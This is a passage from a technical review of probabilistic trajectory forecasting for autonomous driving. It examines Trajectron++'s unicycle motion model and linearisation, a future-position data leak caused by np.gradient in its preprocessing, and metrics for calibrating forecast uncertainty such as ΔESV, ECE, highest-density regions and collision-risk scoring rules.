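If the errors are constant and z divides the cars into a faster and a slower half, the two modes have mean speeds 0.8 m/s above and below the overall mean, and speeds within each mode have a standard deviation of 0.6 m/s. After 4 seconds the modes are centred 3.2 m either side of the overall mean position, and the simple formula gives each mode a standard deviation of 0.85 m. The total standard deviation is 3.3 m, not far from the correct 4 m.

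The forecast distribution still has the wrong shape. Along the road, the smallest region that holds 95 per cent of the forecast probability consists of two separate stretches, and many of the cars are in the 3 m gap between them. The stretches contain the car only 48 per cent of the time. A single Gaussian with the simple formula reaches 51 per cent along one dimension, so using two modes corrects most of the error in the variance but does not improve the coverage.

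More modes would fill the gaps, but z also has to distinguish turning from going straight. The network uses only a few values of z at a time, so if several of them represent different speeds, fewer are left for different manoeuvres.

### The unicycle model for vehicles

A motion model for cars must include heading. The usual choice is the bicycle model, which represents a car by one front and one rear wheel. Salzmann and colleagues rejected it because it requires the other car's centre of mass, wheelbase and front wheel angle, which are very hard to estimate from outside. They instead used a unicycle model, which needs only position, heading and speed. Its controls are usually speed and turning rate, but they replaced speed with acceleration because drivers control a car through its pedals.

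With position (x, y), heading φ, speed v, turning rate ω and acceleration a, the model is

$$\dot x = v\cos\phi, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\phi, \qquad \dot\phi = \omega, \qquad \dot v = a.$$

The dots stand for rates of change. Trajectron++ holds ω and a constant within each time step, which gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \int_0^{\Delta t} (v_t + a_t\tau)\cos(\phi_t + \omega_t\tau)\,d\tau,$$

and the same expression with a sine for y. The heading grows by $\omega_t \Delta t$ and the speed by $a_t \Delta t$. The integral has an exact solution, so the mean controls lead to a smooth curve rather than a chain of straight segments.

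The uncertainty is harder, because the sine and cosine turn a Gaussian over headings into a distribution over positions that is no longer Gaussian. Salzmann and colleagues therefore linearise the model. At each step they replace the curved relation by its tangent at the mean state and mean controls, as an extended Kalman filter does. The covariance of the full state then follows

$$\Sigma_{t+1} = F_t\,\Sigma_t\,F_t^{\top} + G_t\,\Sigma_{u,t}\,G_t^{\top}.$$

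The matrix F contains the effect of a small change in the current state on the next state, and G the effect of a small change in the controls. For a car driving straight along the x axis at constant speed, with the state in the order x, y, φ, v and the controls in the order ω, a, they are

$$F = \begin{bmatrix}1&0&0&\Delta t\\0&1&v\Delta t&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{bmatrix}0&\tfrac12\Delta t^2\\ \tfrac12 v\Delta t^2&0\\ \Delta t&0\\0&\Delta t\end{bmatrix}.$$

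The first row of F shows that an error in speed shifts the car's predicted position forward or back by Δt times that error in every later step. The second row shows that an error in heading shifts it sideways, and by more at higher speed.

The unicycle model carries some persistence that the single integrator lacks, because a burst of unexpected acceleration leaves the car faster from then on. If acceleration errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 m/s², the position along the road has a standard deviation of 3.26 m after eight half-second steps. But drivers can also keep accelerating. If the acceleration error is constant over those steps, the standard deviation is 8 m, and the nominal 95 per cent interval calculated under independence contains the car 58 per cent of the time. The unicycle model still assumes independent errors, but in acceleration rather than velocity,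 which is a milder assumption.

The exact solution for x contains a division by ω, so Salzmann and colleagues switch to a straight-line formula when the turning rate is at most 0.001 radians per second. As printed, this formula does not contain ω. If an implementation also linearises this version, the first column of G is zero, and uncertainty about turning adds nothing to the spread during that step. For a car at 8 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians per second in its turning rate, the sideways spread after 3 seconds should be about 1.7 m. Such an implementation would forecast zero if the mean turning rate stayed below the threshold throughout. Taking the limit of G as ω approaches zero, as in the matrix above, avoids the problem.

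### Where the linearisation fails

A tangent is a good approximation only for small errors. Suppose a car drives 40 m in a straight line, but its heading is uncertain by 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees. A turning-rate error of 0.1 radians per second can cause this in 3 seconds. The possible end points lie on an arc around the starting point, but the linearised forecast places them on the arc's tangent, a straight line across the mean path 40 m ahead.

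On the arc, the average end point is 38.2 m ahead, and the heading error alone causes a standard deviation of 2.4 m in the forward direction. The linearised forecast omits this forward spread, but its sideways spread of 12 m is close to the correct 11.5 m. With a heading uncertainty of 0.05 radians, the average end point would be only 5 cm short and the missing forward spread would be 7 cm. The error grows with the square of the heading uncertainty, so the linearisation works well for a car that keeps its lane but poorly for one that might turn sharply. The approximation also gets worse over long horizons, because heading errors accumulate.

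Separate modes reduce the linearisation error. If one value of z represents turning and another represents going straight, the model linearises around a different mean path for each, and the heading uncertainty around each path is smaller.

Sampling avoids the tangent approximation. A program draws a turning rate and an acceleration for every step, computes the resulting path with the exact equations, and repeats this many times. The sampled end points then lie on the arc. X-TRACK, a later forecaster, obtains its uncertainty this way.

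However, sampling alone does not make errors persist from one step to the next. If the program draws each step's controls independently, their errors cancel out as they do in the formula. The step-by-step sampling decoder of Ivanovic and colleagues can produce persistence because each prediction depends on the action drawn before it. After an unusually strong acceleration, it can predict another one if it has learned this pattern from the data.

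Both the linearised and the sampled forecasts inherit the unicycle model's simplifications. Salzmann and colleagues state that their sampled paths are guaranteed to be dynamically feasible, which is true for a unicycle, but a unicycle, unlike a car, can turn on the spot. The Gaussian over accelerations also has no upper limit, and the equations allow negative speeds. If a car is waiting at a red light and its mean acceleration is zero, it starts by rolling backwards in half of the sampled paths.

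### A loss on velocities or a loss on positions

A model that outputs velocities can be trained by comparing them with the recorded velocities, or by integrating them first and comparing positions. Salzmann and colleagues train their base model on velocities and their full model on positions, with the gradient passing back through the motion model. Ivanovic and colleagues point out that training on positions needs no additional data. Mészáros and colleagues made a similar choice for the part of their model that reconstructs paths, so that the loss includes errors that accumulate during summation.

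The comparison is fairly direct for pedestrians because both versions treat them as single integrators. The table lists the NLLs for the five pedestrian scenes.

| Scene | Loss on velocities | Loss on positions |
|---|---|---|
| ETH | 3.93 | 2.92 |
| Hotel | −0.62 | −1.42 |
| Univ | −0.79 | −1.03 |
| Zara 1 | −1.03 | −1.32 |
| Zara 2 | −1.93 | −2.27 |

The loss on positions did better in every scene. At Hotel, the forecast gave the true positions about 2.2 times as much probability density. The displacement errors barely changed, with the average final error of the best of 20 paths falling from 0.42 to 0.41 m. The gain therefore came mostly from the spread of the forecasts rather than the paths themselves, as one would expect if the base model had treated its velocity errors as independent when adding them up.

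The size of the gains also fits this explanation. In the worked example with a correlation of 0.8, correcting the spread improves the NLL by 1.1 on average over the eight steps. The gains in the table are between 0.2 and 1.0. They could be smaller because the correlations are weaker or because the latent variable had already recovered part of the persistence.

For vehicles on nuScenes, the NLL improved from 0.81 to −4.28 one second ahead and from 0.37 to −1.67 three seconds ahead. The final error after 3 seconds fell from 1.25 to 1.13 m. These gains are much larger, but the full model changes both the loss and the motion model, replacing single integrators with the unicycle, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Salzmann and colleagues also report that slightly more predictions crossed the road boundary after 3 seconds, 3.2 per cent instead of 2.8, and attribute this to the greater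 variability that comes with training on positions.

### Right positions, wrong paths

A loss on positions can correct the spread at every step while the independence assumption stays in place. It does so by changing the velocity forecasts. Take the constant velocity error of 1 m/s again. The correct standard deviation of the position is 0.5 m after one step, 1 m after two and 4 m after eight. To reach these values with independent errors, the network has to report a velocity standard deviation of

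$$\sigma_n = \sqrt{2n-1}\ \text{ m/s}$$

in step n, which rises from 1 m/s in the first step to 3.9 m/s in the eighth. The true figure is 1 m/s throughout. Every position forecast is now calibrated and nearly every velocity forecast is wrong.

The sampled paths are wrong as well. Between the seventh and eighth steps, which are half a second apart, the change in sampled speed has a standard deviation of 5.3 m/s. That corresponds to an acceleration of 10.6 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road, whereas the real cars in this example do not accelerate unexpectedly.

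Predictions that depend on more than one time step are also worse. A real car that is 2 m further along than expected after 2 seconds will be 4 m further along after 4 seconds. Among the sampled paths that are 2 m ahead after 2 seconds, the average is still 2 m ahead after 4 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.5 m. The loss does not penalise this because it scores each position separately.

Scoring positions separately also affects the choice of mode in training. The loss multiplies the densities of all the positions, as though each were new evidence about the manoeuvre. When the error is constant, the second position adds almost no information to the first. If each position on its own makes a "fast" mode twice as likely as a "slow" one, the correct ratio for the whole path is still 2 to 1, but the product over eight steps is 256 to 1. Training then assigns cars to overlapping modes with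 far too much certainty, and each mode becomes too narrow.

Even a model trained with a loss on positions cannot produce some spreads. For example, cars approaching a stop line may brake early or late, so their position halfway there is uncertain by 2 m, but nearly all of them stop within half a metre of the line. With independent errors, the variance of a single integrator can only grow, and the same holds for a unicycle on a straight road. The best compromise is a standard deviation of 1.5 m at both points. The forecast is then overconfident halfway, where its 95 per cent interval contains the car 85 per cent of the time, and three times too wide at the line. Separate modes for early and late braking can reduce this problem, but they require more values of z.

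Mészáros and colleagues tested predictions of whole paths. They took two recorded pedestrian paths that led in different directions and created 3,000 futures by scaling each path by a random factor with a standard deviation of 15 per cent. One number determined how far a pedestrian got at every step, so the errors were almost perfectly correlated. They compared the learned distribution with the true one using a divergence that is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. Trajectron++ scored 0.998, which they attributed to the missing correlation between time steps. Their own model, which applies a normalising flow to a compressed description of the whole path, scored 0.683. A normalising flow reshapes a simple Gaussian through a series of reversible functions.

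This test is close to a worst case because the true paths occupy such a small part of the space of possible paths that even slightly jagged paths hardly overlap with them. A model can therefore score near 1 even if its forecasts at each step are good. In a second test with more varied pedestrian paths, all the models scored above 0.98.

On recordings of vehicles, the advantage mostly disappears. At German roundabouts the two models had practically the same NLL, −42.04 for Trajectron++ and −42.06 for the flow, although the best of 20 paths from the flow ended closer to the true position, at 1.38 m compared with 1.66 m. On nuScenes, Trajectron++ had the better NLL, 10.3 compared with 16.5. A model of whole paths can represent persistence, but its distribution is harder to learn, and on real traffic that difficulty can outweigh the benefit.

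### Future positions in the inputs

The published results for Trajectron++ have a more basic problem. The network receives past velocities and accelerations as inputs, and the original code computed them with np.gradient, a function from the Python library NumPy. Away from the ends of a sequence, this function uses central differences, which take one value before and one value after the point in question:

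$$v_t = \frac{p_{t+1} - p_{t-1}}{2\Delta t}.$$

The code applied it to the whole recorded track before dividing the track into past and future. The velocity at the last observed step therefore contained the next position. Applying the function again to get the acceleration reached one step further:

$$a_t = \frac{v_{t+1} - v_{t-1}}{2\Delta t} = \frac{p_{t+2} - 2p_t + p_{t-2}}{4\Delta t^2}.$$

Anyone who has the past positions can rearrange the two equations and recover the future ones exactly:

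$$p_{t+1} = p_{t-1} + 2\Delta t\, v_t, \qquad p_{t+2} = 2p_t - p_{t-2} + 4\Delta t^2 a_t.$$

A network can easily learn this sum. In the pedestrian data, where each step lasts 0.4 seconds, the sum reveals the first 0.8 of the 4.8 seconds that the model is supposed to predict.

Users reported the fault in issues 26, 40 and 53 of the project's code repository. InhwanBae (2022), in *Issues in dataset preprocessing and ADE/FDE results*, traced it to the branch named after the 2020 conference and noted that the later code no longer had it. By then other groups had built on the faulty version. One group, which developed the DisDis model, replaced its published results after this report. *MGF* (2024), which introduces another pedestrian forecaster, warns that the same error improved the scores of several models based on Trajectron++, and that fixing it usually makes the scores much worse.

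*Joint Metrics Matter* (2023) retrained Trajectron++ on pedestrian data with the repaired code and measured the best of 20 paths. Over the five scenes, the average error was 0.316 m and the final error 0.548 m. Salzmann and colleagues had published averages of 0.21 and 0.41 m for the version trained on positions, although the figures for the individual scenes in their paper average 0.24 and 0.45 m. The average error rose proportionally more than the final error, which is consistent with a leak that reveals the earliest positions. The correction also changed the ranking. Trajectron++ would have had the lowest average error in the new comparison at 0.21 m, ahead of MemoNet at 0.219 m, but its corrected error of 0.316 m put it behind five other published models. *PMM-Net* (2024) still lists Trajectron++ as a baseline with uncorrected errors of 0.19 and 0.41 m.

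The fault may also have affected the vehicle results, but this is less certain. In *Smooth-Trajectron++*, Westerhout, Schumann and Zgonnikov (2023) retrained the original model on nuScenes with the public code and published settings, and their results were far worse.

| Vehicles on nuScenes | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final error, published | 0.07 m | 0.45 m | 1.14 m | 2.20 m |
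| Final error, retrained | 0.43 m | 1.17 m | 2.32 m | 3.87 m |
| Final error, constant velocity (published) | 0.32 m | 0.89 m | 1.70 m | 2.73 m |
| NLL, published | −4.17 | −2.74 | −1.62 | −0.71 |
| NLL, retrained | −1.76 | −0.60 | 0.24 | 0.93 |

Westerhout and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they suggest a different version of the dataset, settings that differed from those in the paper, or mistakes in their own reproduction. But the pattern of errors points to the leak. At two steps per second, the two leaked positions cover exactly the first second, where the published error is suspiciously small. The published error increases more than sixfold from the first second to the next, while the errors of the constant-velocity rule and the retrained model each increase less than threefold.

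Besides the leak, something else probably went wrong in the retraining or differed between the two set-ups. The retrained model does worse than the constant-velocity rule at every horizon, and by more than a metre after 4 seconds, which a working forecaster should not do. Leaked velocities may also have lowered the published baseline's error, but only by about a ninth after 4 seconds for a car that accelerates or brakes steadily.

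The first second matters most for the predicted uncertainty. The published forecasts have standard deviations below 5 cm there, which are easy to achieve if the inputs reveal the positions to be predicted. The retrained model's NLL of −1.76 allows standard deviations of up to 17 cm. On the road, a car can compute velocities only from positions it has already observed. A network trained on leaked inputs would still make narrow forecasts, but its errors would grow several times larger. It would therefore be severely overconfident at short range, where a planner has the least time to react.

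The comparison used the same inputs for both losses, so the leak alone does not explain why the loss on positions did better. The gain could still differ in size on clean data, particularly for predictions one second ahead, where the published improvement is largest and the leak would have helped most.

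## How calibration is measured

Checking whether a forecast is overconfident requires comparing its stated probabilities with what road users then did. This is easy for a single number, such as the distance a car travels, because the model can output a value that the distance should stay below with probability 0.9. Positions in a plane have no natural order from low to high, so *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (2024) defines calibration for forecasts with several coordinates using prediction sets, which are regions that should contain the true value with a stated probability.

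### The squared Mahalanobis distance

For a single Gaussian, the natural regions are ellipses around the mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance tells which ellipse the true position y lies on:

$$d^2 = (y-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (y-\mu).$$

The Mahalanobis distance d measures the error in standard deviations and takes direction into account. If a forecast has a standard deviation of 2 m along the road and 0.5 m across it, an error of 2 m along the road gives d = 1 and an error of 2 m to the side gives d = 4.

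If the forecast is right, the rescaled error $\Sigma^{-1/2}(y-\mu)$ has two independent coordinates, each Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of their squares is d², and it follows the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Adding up the density over rings of radius s gives the probability that the true position lies within r standard deviations:

$$P(d \le r) = \int_0^r \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-s^2/2}\; 2\pi s \, ds = 1 - e^{-r^2/2}.$$

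The ideal coverage is therefore 0.39 at one sigma, 0.86 at two and 0.99 at three.

The mean of d² should be 2. Over N independent forecasts, the average has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{N}$, so with 1,000 forecasts it should fall between 1.88 and 2.12 in 95 per cent of tests. But the average can be 2 even when the forecasts are miscalibrated. If d² averages 3.6 in half of the scenes and 0.4 in the other half, the overall average is still 2, but the 95 per cent ellipse contains only 81 per cent of the cars in the first half. For this reason, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, compare the whole distribution of d² with the chi-squared curve. The forecasts are underconfident if too many values are small and overconfident if too many are large.

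### Coverage at one, two and three sigma

Postnikov, Gamayunov and Ferrer (2021), in *CovarianceNet*, counted how many true positions fell inside the one-sigma and three-sigma ellipses. Ivanovic and colleagues made the same count at one, two and three sigma and subtracted the ideal coverage. They call the result the delta empirical sigma value (ΔESV), which is negative when the predictions are overconfident.

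If a model's errors are 1.5 times as large as its predicted sigma, its one-sigma ellipse reaches only two-thirds of a true standard deviation, and the coverage at $i$ sigma is $1 - e^{-i^2/(2 \times 1.5^2)}$. The table also shows a model whose errors are half as large as predicted.

| | One sigma | Two sigma | Three sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal coverage | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Coverage, errors 1.5 times the predicted sigma | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
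| ΔESV | −0.19 | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Coverage, errors half the predicted sigma | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ΔESV | +0.47 | +0.13 | +0.01 |

The three-sigma value can never rise above +0.01, so it is almost useless for detecting underconfidence. The value of −0.12 means that 13.5 per cent of cars end up outside the three-sigma region, about twelve times the expected 1.1 per cent, even though it is the closest to zero of the three overconfident values.

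It is also easy to measure calibration against the wrong target. *HSFM-Σnn* (2020), an earlier pedestrian forecaster from the CovarianceNet group, uses a target of about 64 per cent of positions within one sigma, which is close to the value for one dimension. A model that met this target in two dimensions would have a sigma 43 per cent too large. Postnikov and colleagues later used a target close to 39 per cent, the correct value for a two-dimensional Gaussian.

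### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

A reliability diagram extends the comparison to all probability levels. For each stated level p, one plots the share of true positions inside the region of that level. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, overconfident ones below it. If the errors are s times the predicted sigma, the curve is

$$c(p) = 1 - (1-p)^{1/s^2}.$$

With s = 1.5, the 50 per cent region contains 27 per cent of the cars and the 95 per cent region contains 74 per cent.

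The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between the curve and the diagonal over M levels:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \lvert c(p_m) - p_m \rvert.$$

For s = 1.5, the ECE is 0.19. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* reports essentially the same quantity, averaged over 100 levels, as the mean absolute ΔESV. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the gap at right angles to the diagonal, following *Expanding the Deployment Envelope of Behavior Prediction via Adaptive Meta-Learning* (Ivanovic, Harrison and Pavone, 2022). This divides every gap by √2, so the ECE for the same forecasts is 0.14. ECE values from different papers are comparable only if the papers measure the gap in the same way.

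ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. If the errors are smaller than predicted by a factor of 1.5, rather than larger, the curve bends above the diagonal, but the ECE is still exactly 0.19. A planner would brake too late with the overconfident model and too early with the underconfident one.

ECE also shows little of what happens in the tails. Suppose a forecast is perfectly calibrated for 98 cars in 100, but the other two make a turn the model did not predict and end up 20 standard deviations away. Every region then contains 98 per cent of the cars it should, so the ECE is 0.01, but the average NLL rises by 4.

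Shah and colleagues got such a result with a baseline that assumes each car keeps its current velocity and always reports a standard deviation of 14 cm. On three-second forecasts for nuPlan, the baseline had a lower ECE than Trajectron++ (0.08 versus 0.17) but a much worse average NLL (40 versus −1.5). The fixed spread is probably too wide for parked cars and far too narrow for turning ones, and these errors partly cancel in the pooled coverage.

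In *Reliable Probabilistic Human Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Applications*, Hetzel, Reichert and colleagues (2024) compute the gap at 99 levels for every time step, then report 1 minus the average gap and 1 minus the largest gap. By their standard, a thoroughly reliable model should reach 0.95 on the first score and 0.90 on the second. The model with s = 1.5 would score 0.81 and 0.71. They also measure sharpness by the area of the 68 and 95 per cent regions.

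The largest gap is useful when errors change with the horizon. Postnikov and colleagues found that the average one-sigma coverage of Trajectron++ on pedestrian data was close to ideal only because the forecasts were underconfident at short horizons and overconfident at longer ones.

### Regions for mixtures

A mixture has no single mean or covariance, so d² is not defined for it. The usual replacement is the highest-density region, which *Probabilistic Symmetry for Multi-Agent Dynamics* (2022) describes as the smallest region that holds the required probability. At a junction, this region can be two separate patches, one on the road ahead and another in the side street.

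*Probabilistic Symmetry for Multi-Agent Dynamics* finds the region by dividing the plane into small cells and collecting the densest. Hetzel and colleagues avoid the grid. They draw N random positions $z_i$ from the forecast f and count how many have a density at least as high as the true position y:

$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(z_i) \ge f(y)\big].$$

The result is the level of the smallest highest-density region that contains y. If the forecasts are calibrated, these levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their cumulative distribution is the reliability curve. For a single Gaussian the method gives $1 - e^{-d^2/2}$, the same as the chi-squared calculation.

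At the example junction, let "straight" have a weight of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 3 m in each direction, and "right" a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1 m. The car goes straight and ends up 3 m beyond the mean, where the density is 0.0075 per square metre. Of the positions sampled from "straight", 39 per cent have a higher density. Of those sampled from "right", where the distribution is much more concentrated, 84 per cent do. The level is therefore

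$$0.7 \times 0.39 + 0.3 \times 0.84 = 0.53,$$

and the car lies on the edge of the 53 per cent region. With 1,000 samples the standard error of this level is 1.6 percentage points, and with 20 samples it is 11.

### Scoring only the most likely mode

A shortcut is to test only the ellipses of the mode with the highest weight. Postnikov and colleagues did this for Trajectron++, using the most probable of its 25 Gaussians.

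The shortcut can give a perfect forecast a poor score. At the junction, it leaves out the 30% of cars that turn right, so coverage is 0.7 times the ideal and ΔESV is −0.12, −0.26 and −0.30 at one, two and three sigma. Unlike the shortfall from a sigma that is too small, this one does not shrink at three sigma, because even a larger ellipse around the wrong manoeuvre will not include the missing cars.

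Near-duplicate modes lead to the same false conclusion in a different way. If many components with a standard deviation of 0.5 m together form a correct distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m, testing the central one alone gives ΔESV of −0.28, −0.47 and −0.31. These values describe the forecast a planner gets if it keeps only the top mode, and are of little use for judging the full forecast. A ΔESV for a mixture is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers tested the top mode or the full mixture.

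Displacement errors have the opposite bias. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) warns that the error of the most probable mode favours single-mode models, even when their paths are unrealistic, because they are trained to minimise that average error.

### Calibration of the mode probabilities

A model's predicted regions can have the correct coverage even when its mode probabilities are wrong. Suppose a model always gives "straight" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each, with the correct mean and the same spread for both, while the true shares are 0.7 and 0.3. Its 90 per cent region then consists of the 90 per cent ellipse of each mode, so it contains a car with probability 0.9 whether the car goes straight or turns right. Coverage is correct at every level, whatever share of cars turns, so the error cannot be detected with ECE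 or ΔESV.

Mode probabilities therefore need their own test, and *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* reports one. The test groups forecasts by the probability they assign to a manoeuvre and compares that probability with how often the manoeuvre occurs. If a calibrated model makes 1,000 forecasts that each assign a right turn a probability of 0.3, between about 272 and 328 of them should be followed by a right turn.

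Deciding which mode occurred is difficult. Assigning each true path to the nearest predicted one works at a junction, but it divides cars almost arbitrarily between two modes that both go straight. A rule based on the map, such as whether the car entered the side street, is clear, but the tester then has to add up the probability that all modes assign to that outcome.

### What the likelihood scores mix together

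NLL penalises wrong mode probabilities and missed turns, so it detects some errors that coverage tests miss. But it also depends on accuracy and sharpness. *DD-MDN* splits the NLL of a single Gaussian into an error term, $\tfrac12 d^2$, and a term for the spread alone, which is not possible for a mixture. A model with errors of 1 m and a correct sigma of 1 m has an average NLL of 2.8. Another has errors of 0.5 m but reports a sigma of 0.3 m. Its NLL is better, at 2.2, although its 95 per cent region contains the car only 66 per cent of the time. The lower NLL rightly reflects more accurate forecasts, but it is not evidence of calibration. Reporting the average $d^2$ as well would reveal the miscalibration, since it would be 5.6 instead of 2.

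For models that only return sampled paths, the score also depends on the kernel density estimate. In two dimensions, Scott's rule makes the kernel width proportional to $N^{-1/6}$, where N is the number of samples. At the junction, the estimate widens a standard deviation of 2 m to 5.1 m with 100 samples, 3.5 m with 2,000 and 3.0 m with 10,000, so the same model gets a different score at each sample size.

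*DD-MDN* uses 10,000 samples to estimate the density for rival models that don't provide one. *FlowATC* (2026), which forecasts aircraft paths, sets the kernel width by Scott's rule with a minimum width, and treats the result as an approximate log score, not an exactly proper one. Ivanovic, Harrison and Pavone use a kernel density estimate as a training loss. They widen the kernels with the forecast horizon by summing the predicted covariances of the steps up to that point, and warn that with a fixed width, samples at later steps could make the training gradients extremely noisy.

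Best-of-several errors such as minFDE ignore the stated probabilities, so they contain no information about calibration at all.

*Probabilistic Symmetry for Multi-Agent Dynamics* proposes a score that combines coverage and sharpness in units of area. The score is the area of the prediction region plus, if the true position lies outside it, the extra area needed to reach that position divided by the region's permitted miss rate. For a 95 per cent region, each square metre of extra area adds 20 square metres to the score.

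### Average coverage and coverage in particular scenes

All these tests average over scenes. On a motorway, let one car in twenty be drifting towards the lane marking when the model makes its forecast. The 95 per cent region contains 99 per cent of the other cars but only 20 per cent of the drifting ones. Overall coverage is

$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.95.$$

Marginal coverage is averaged over all scenes, while conditional coverage is measured within a given kind of scene. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021) describes an intermediate requirement, distribution calibration, under which the outcomes across all cases that receive the same forecast must follow the forecast distribution. This implies calibration at every probability level, but a model that cannot distinguish drifting cars from others can still satisfy it by issuing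 one broad forecast for both.

A direct check is to compute coverage separately for groups of scenes. The groups must depend only on what was known at the time of the forecast, because grouping by what happened later can make even a perfect forecast look miscalibrated. For example, if a perfect forecast gives a lane change a probability of 1 per cent, its 95 per cent region can leave out the neighbouring lane, and coverage among the cars that later changed lane would then be zero.

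### Coverage at each step and over the whole path

A planner relies on a car staying inside its predicted regions throughout the manoeuvre, but calibration at each step does not determine how often this happens. If the 95 per cent regions are calibrated at each of six steps, the chance of this can be anywhere from 70 per cent, if no car leaves its region at more than one step, to 95 per cent, if the same cars leave it at every step.

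To guarantee 95 per cent coverage of the whole path, regardless of how misses at different steps overlap, each step needs a coverage level of 99.2 per cent. For Gaussian forecasts, this makes every ellipse 26 per cent wider. Hetzel and colleagues measure reliability at each step, and Shah and colleagues also set their planner's coverage level per step. *DD-MDN* outputs one mixture for individual steps and another for whole paths, but its reliability is also scored using confidence regions at individual steps.

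### Scoring a predicted collision risk

Some planners reduce the forecasts to one number, the probability of a collision at the next step. Serfling and colleagues test this number directly. With $\hat P_t$ for the predicted risk and $C_t$ equal to 1 if a collision occurs and 0 otherwise, they use two proper scoring rules:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac1N\sum_t (\hat P_t - C_t)^2, \qquad \mathrm{log\ loss} = -\frac1N\sum_t \big[C_t\log \hat P_t + (1-C_t)\log(1-\hat P_t)\big].$$

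The Brier score and the log loss are both lowest on average when the stated risk is the true one, but the log loss rises much more when the risk of a rare event is understated. If collisions occur in 5 per cent of steps, lowering a constant forecast from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the Brier score from 0.048 to 0.050 and the log loss from 0.20 to 0.35. With a stated risk of one in a million, the log loss reaches 0.69 while the Brier score stays at 0.050.

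Serfling and colleagues found the same contrast when they deliberately distorted the uncertainty of a simulated robot among pedestrians. In the densest scene, with overconfident localisation in both cases, the Brier score was 0.047 with an overconfident pedestrian predictor and 0.035 with an underconfident one. The log losses were 1.04 and 0.13, respectively. The robot drove differently in each case, so the scores do not come from identical situations.

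With the underconfident predictor, the mean predicted risk was 1.6 per cent, but the robot came within the collision distance in 4.1 per cent of steps, a difference the scores do not show. Position forecasts that are too wide can therefore still lead a planner to underestimate collision risk, so its risk estimates should be tested separately.

### How many cases a 99.9 per cent region needs

Safety depends on prediction regions that should almost always contain the vehicle's true position. These regions are the hardest to check, and their miss rates are the most sensitive, in relative terms, to small errors in sigma. If the true errors are 10 per cent larger than predicted, the miss rate of a 95 per cent region rises from 5 to 8.4 per cent, but that of a 99.9 per cent region more than triples, from 0.1 to 0.33 per cent.

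A calibrated 99.9 per cent region misses once on average in 1,000 test cases, so seeing no misses or two would not show whether a region is calibrated. In 10,000 independent cases, the calibrated region misses ten times on average, and a region with twice the permitted miss rate misses twenty times. Rejecting any model with 16 or more misses would reject the miscalibrated region 84 per cent of the time and the calibrated one 5 per cent of the time.

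The test cases must be independent, which successive forecasts for the same car half a second apart are not. Checking the 99.9 per cent region for a situation that occurs once in a hundred encounters requires 10,000 examples of that situation, or about a million encounters. Even the highD dataset contains only 5,600 complete lane changes. For mixtures, the ranking method also requires more computation, because only one of 1,000 positions sampled from a forecast is expected to lie outside its 99.9 per cent region, too few to locate the boundary.

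## What measurements show about calibration

Two studies measured how well Trajectron++ is calibrated on vehicles, with conflicting results. Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues, in their work on state uncertainty, found it badly overconfident on nuScenes. Shah and colleagues tested it on two other driving datasets and called it systematically underconfident. A planner should widen the predicted regions if the first study is right, but shrink them if the second is.

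### Passing on the tracker's uncertainty

Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues append to each state the tracker's estimate of its covariance, $\hat\Sigma$, before passing both to the Trajectron++ encoder. They leave the rest of the network unchanged, except that they omit the map to keep the comparison with earlier models fair.

The extra input did not widen the forecasts by itself, so they also changed the loss. For each value of z, training now maximises

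$$\log p(y \mid x, z) - D_B\big(p(y \mid x, z),\ \mathcal{N}(y, \hat\Sigma)\big).$$

The second distribution is a Gaussian centred on the true future position, with the tracker's covariance. $D_B$ is the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero when two distributions are equal. For a predicted Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ it is

$$D_B = \tfrac18 (\mu-y)^\top \bar\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-y) + \tfrac12\log\frac{\det\bar\Sigma}{\sqrt{\det\Sigma\,\det\hat\Sigma}}, \qquad \bar\Sigma = \tfrac12(\Sigma+\hat\Sigma).$$

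Of the two other distances tested, the Hellinger distance often reached its maximum of 1, which can stall training, and the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence gave similar values but took longer to compute.

The tracker's covariance describes how precisely a tracker can locate a car, whereas a forecast has to describe where the driver might go. The added term pulls the second towards the first. For one coordinate, let e be the standard deviation of the forecast errors and r that of the tracker. The expected distance is then lowest at

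$$\sigma^2 = \tfrac12\left(e^2 + \sqrt{e^4 + 4r^4}\right),$$

which is larger than e² whenever r is above zero. A model trained on the distance alone should therefore be underconfident. With e = 0.5 m and r = 1 m it would report a σ of 1.06 m, and its one-sigma ellipse would contain 90 per cent of cars instead of 39. When the log-likelihood is included, the best σ is 0.58 m, which is only slightly too wide.

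The distance term has the drawback of favouring a single mode. For a mixture, it is the average of the components' distances, weighted by their probabilities, so it is lowest when the closest component has all the weight. In the junction example, with a standard deviation of 2 m for both manoeuvres and 1 m for the tracker, the distance is about 0.6 for the manoeuvre the driver chose and 24 for the other. If training adjusts the mode probabilities to reduce this term as well as to raise the log-likelihood, the optimal probability for the right turn falls from 0.30 to 0.03. Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues report that a model trained only on the distance predicts a single mode, and that with both terms the other modes are visible but faint.

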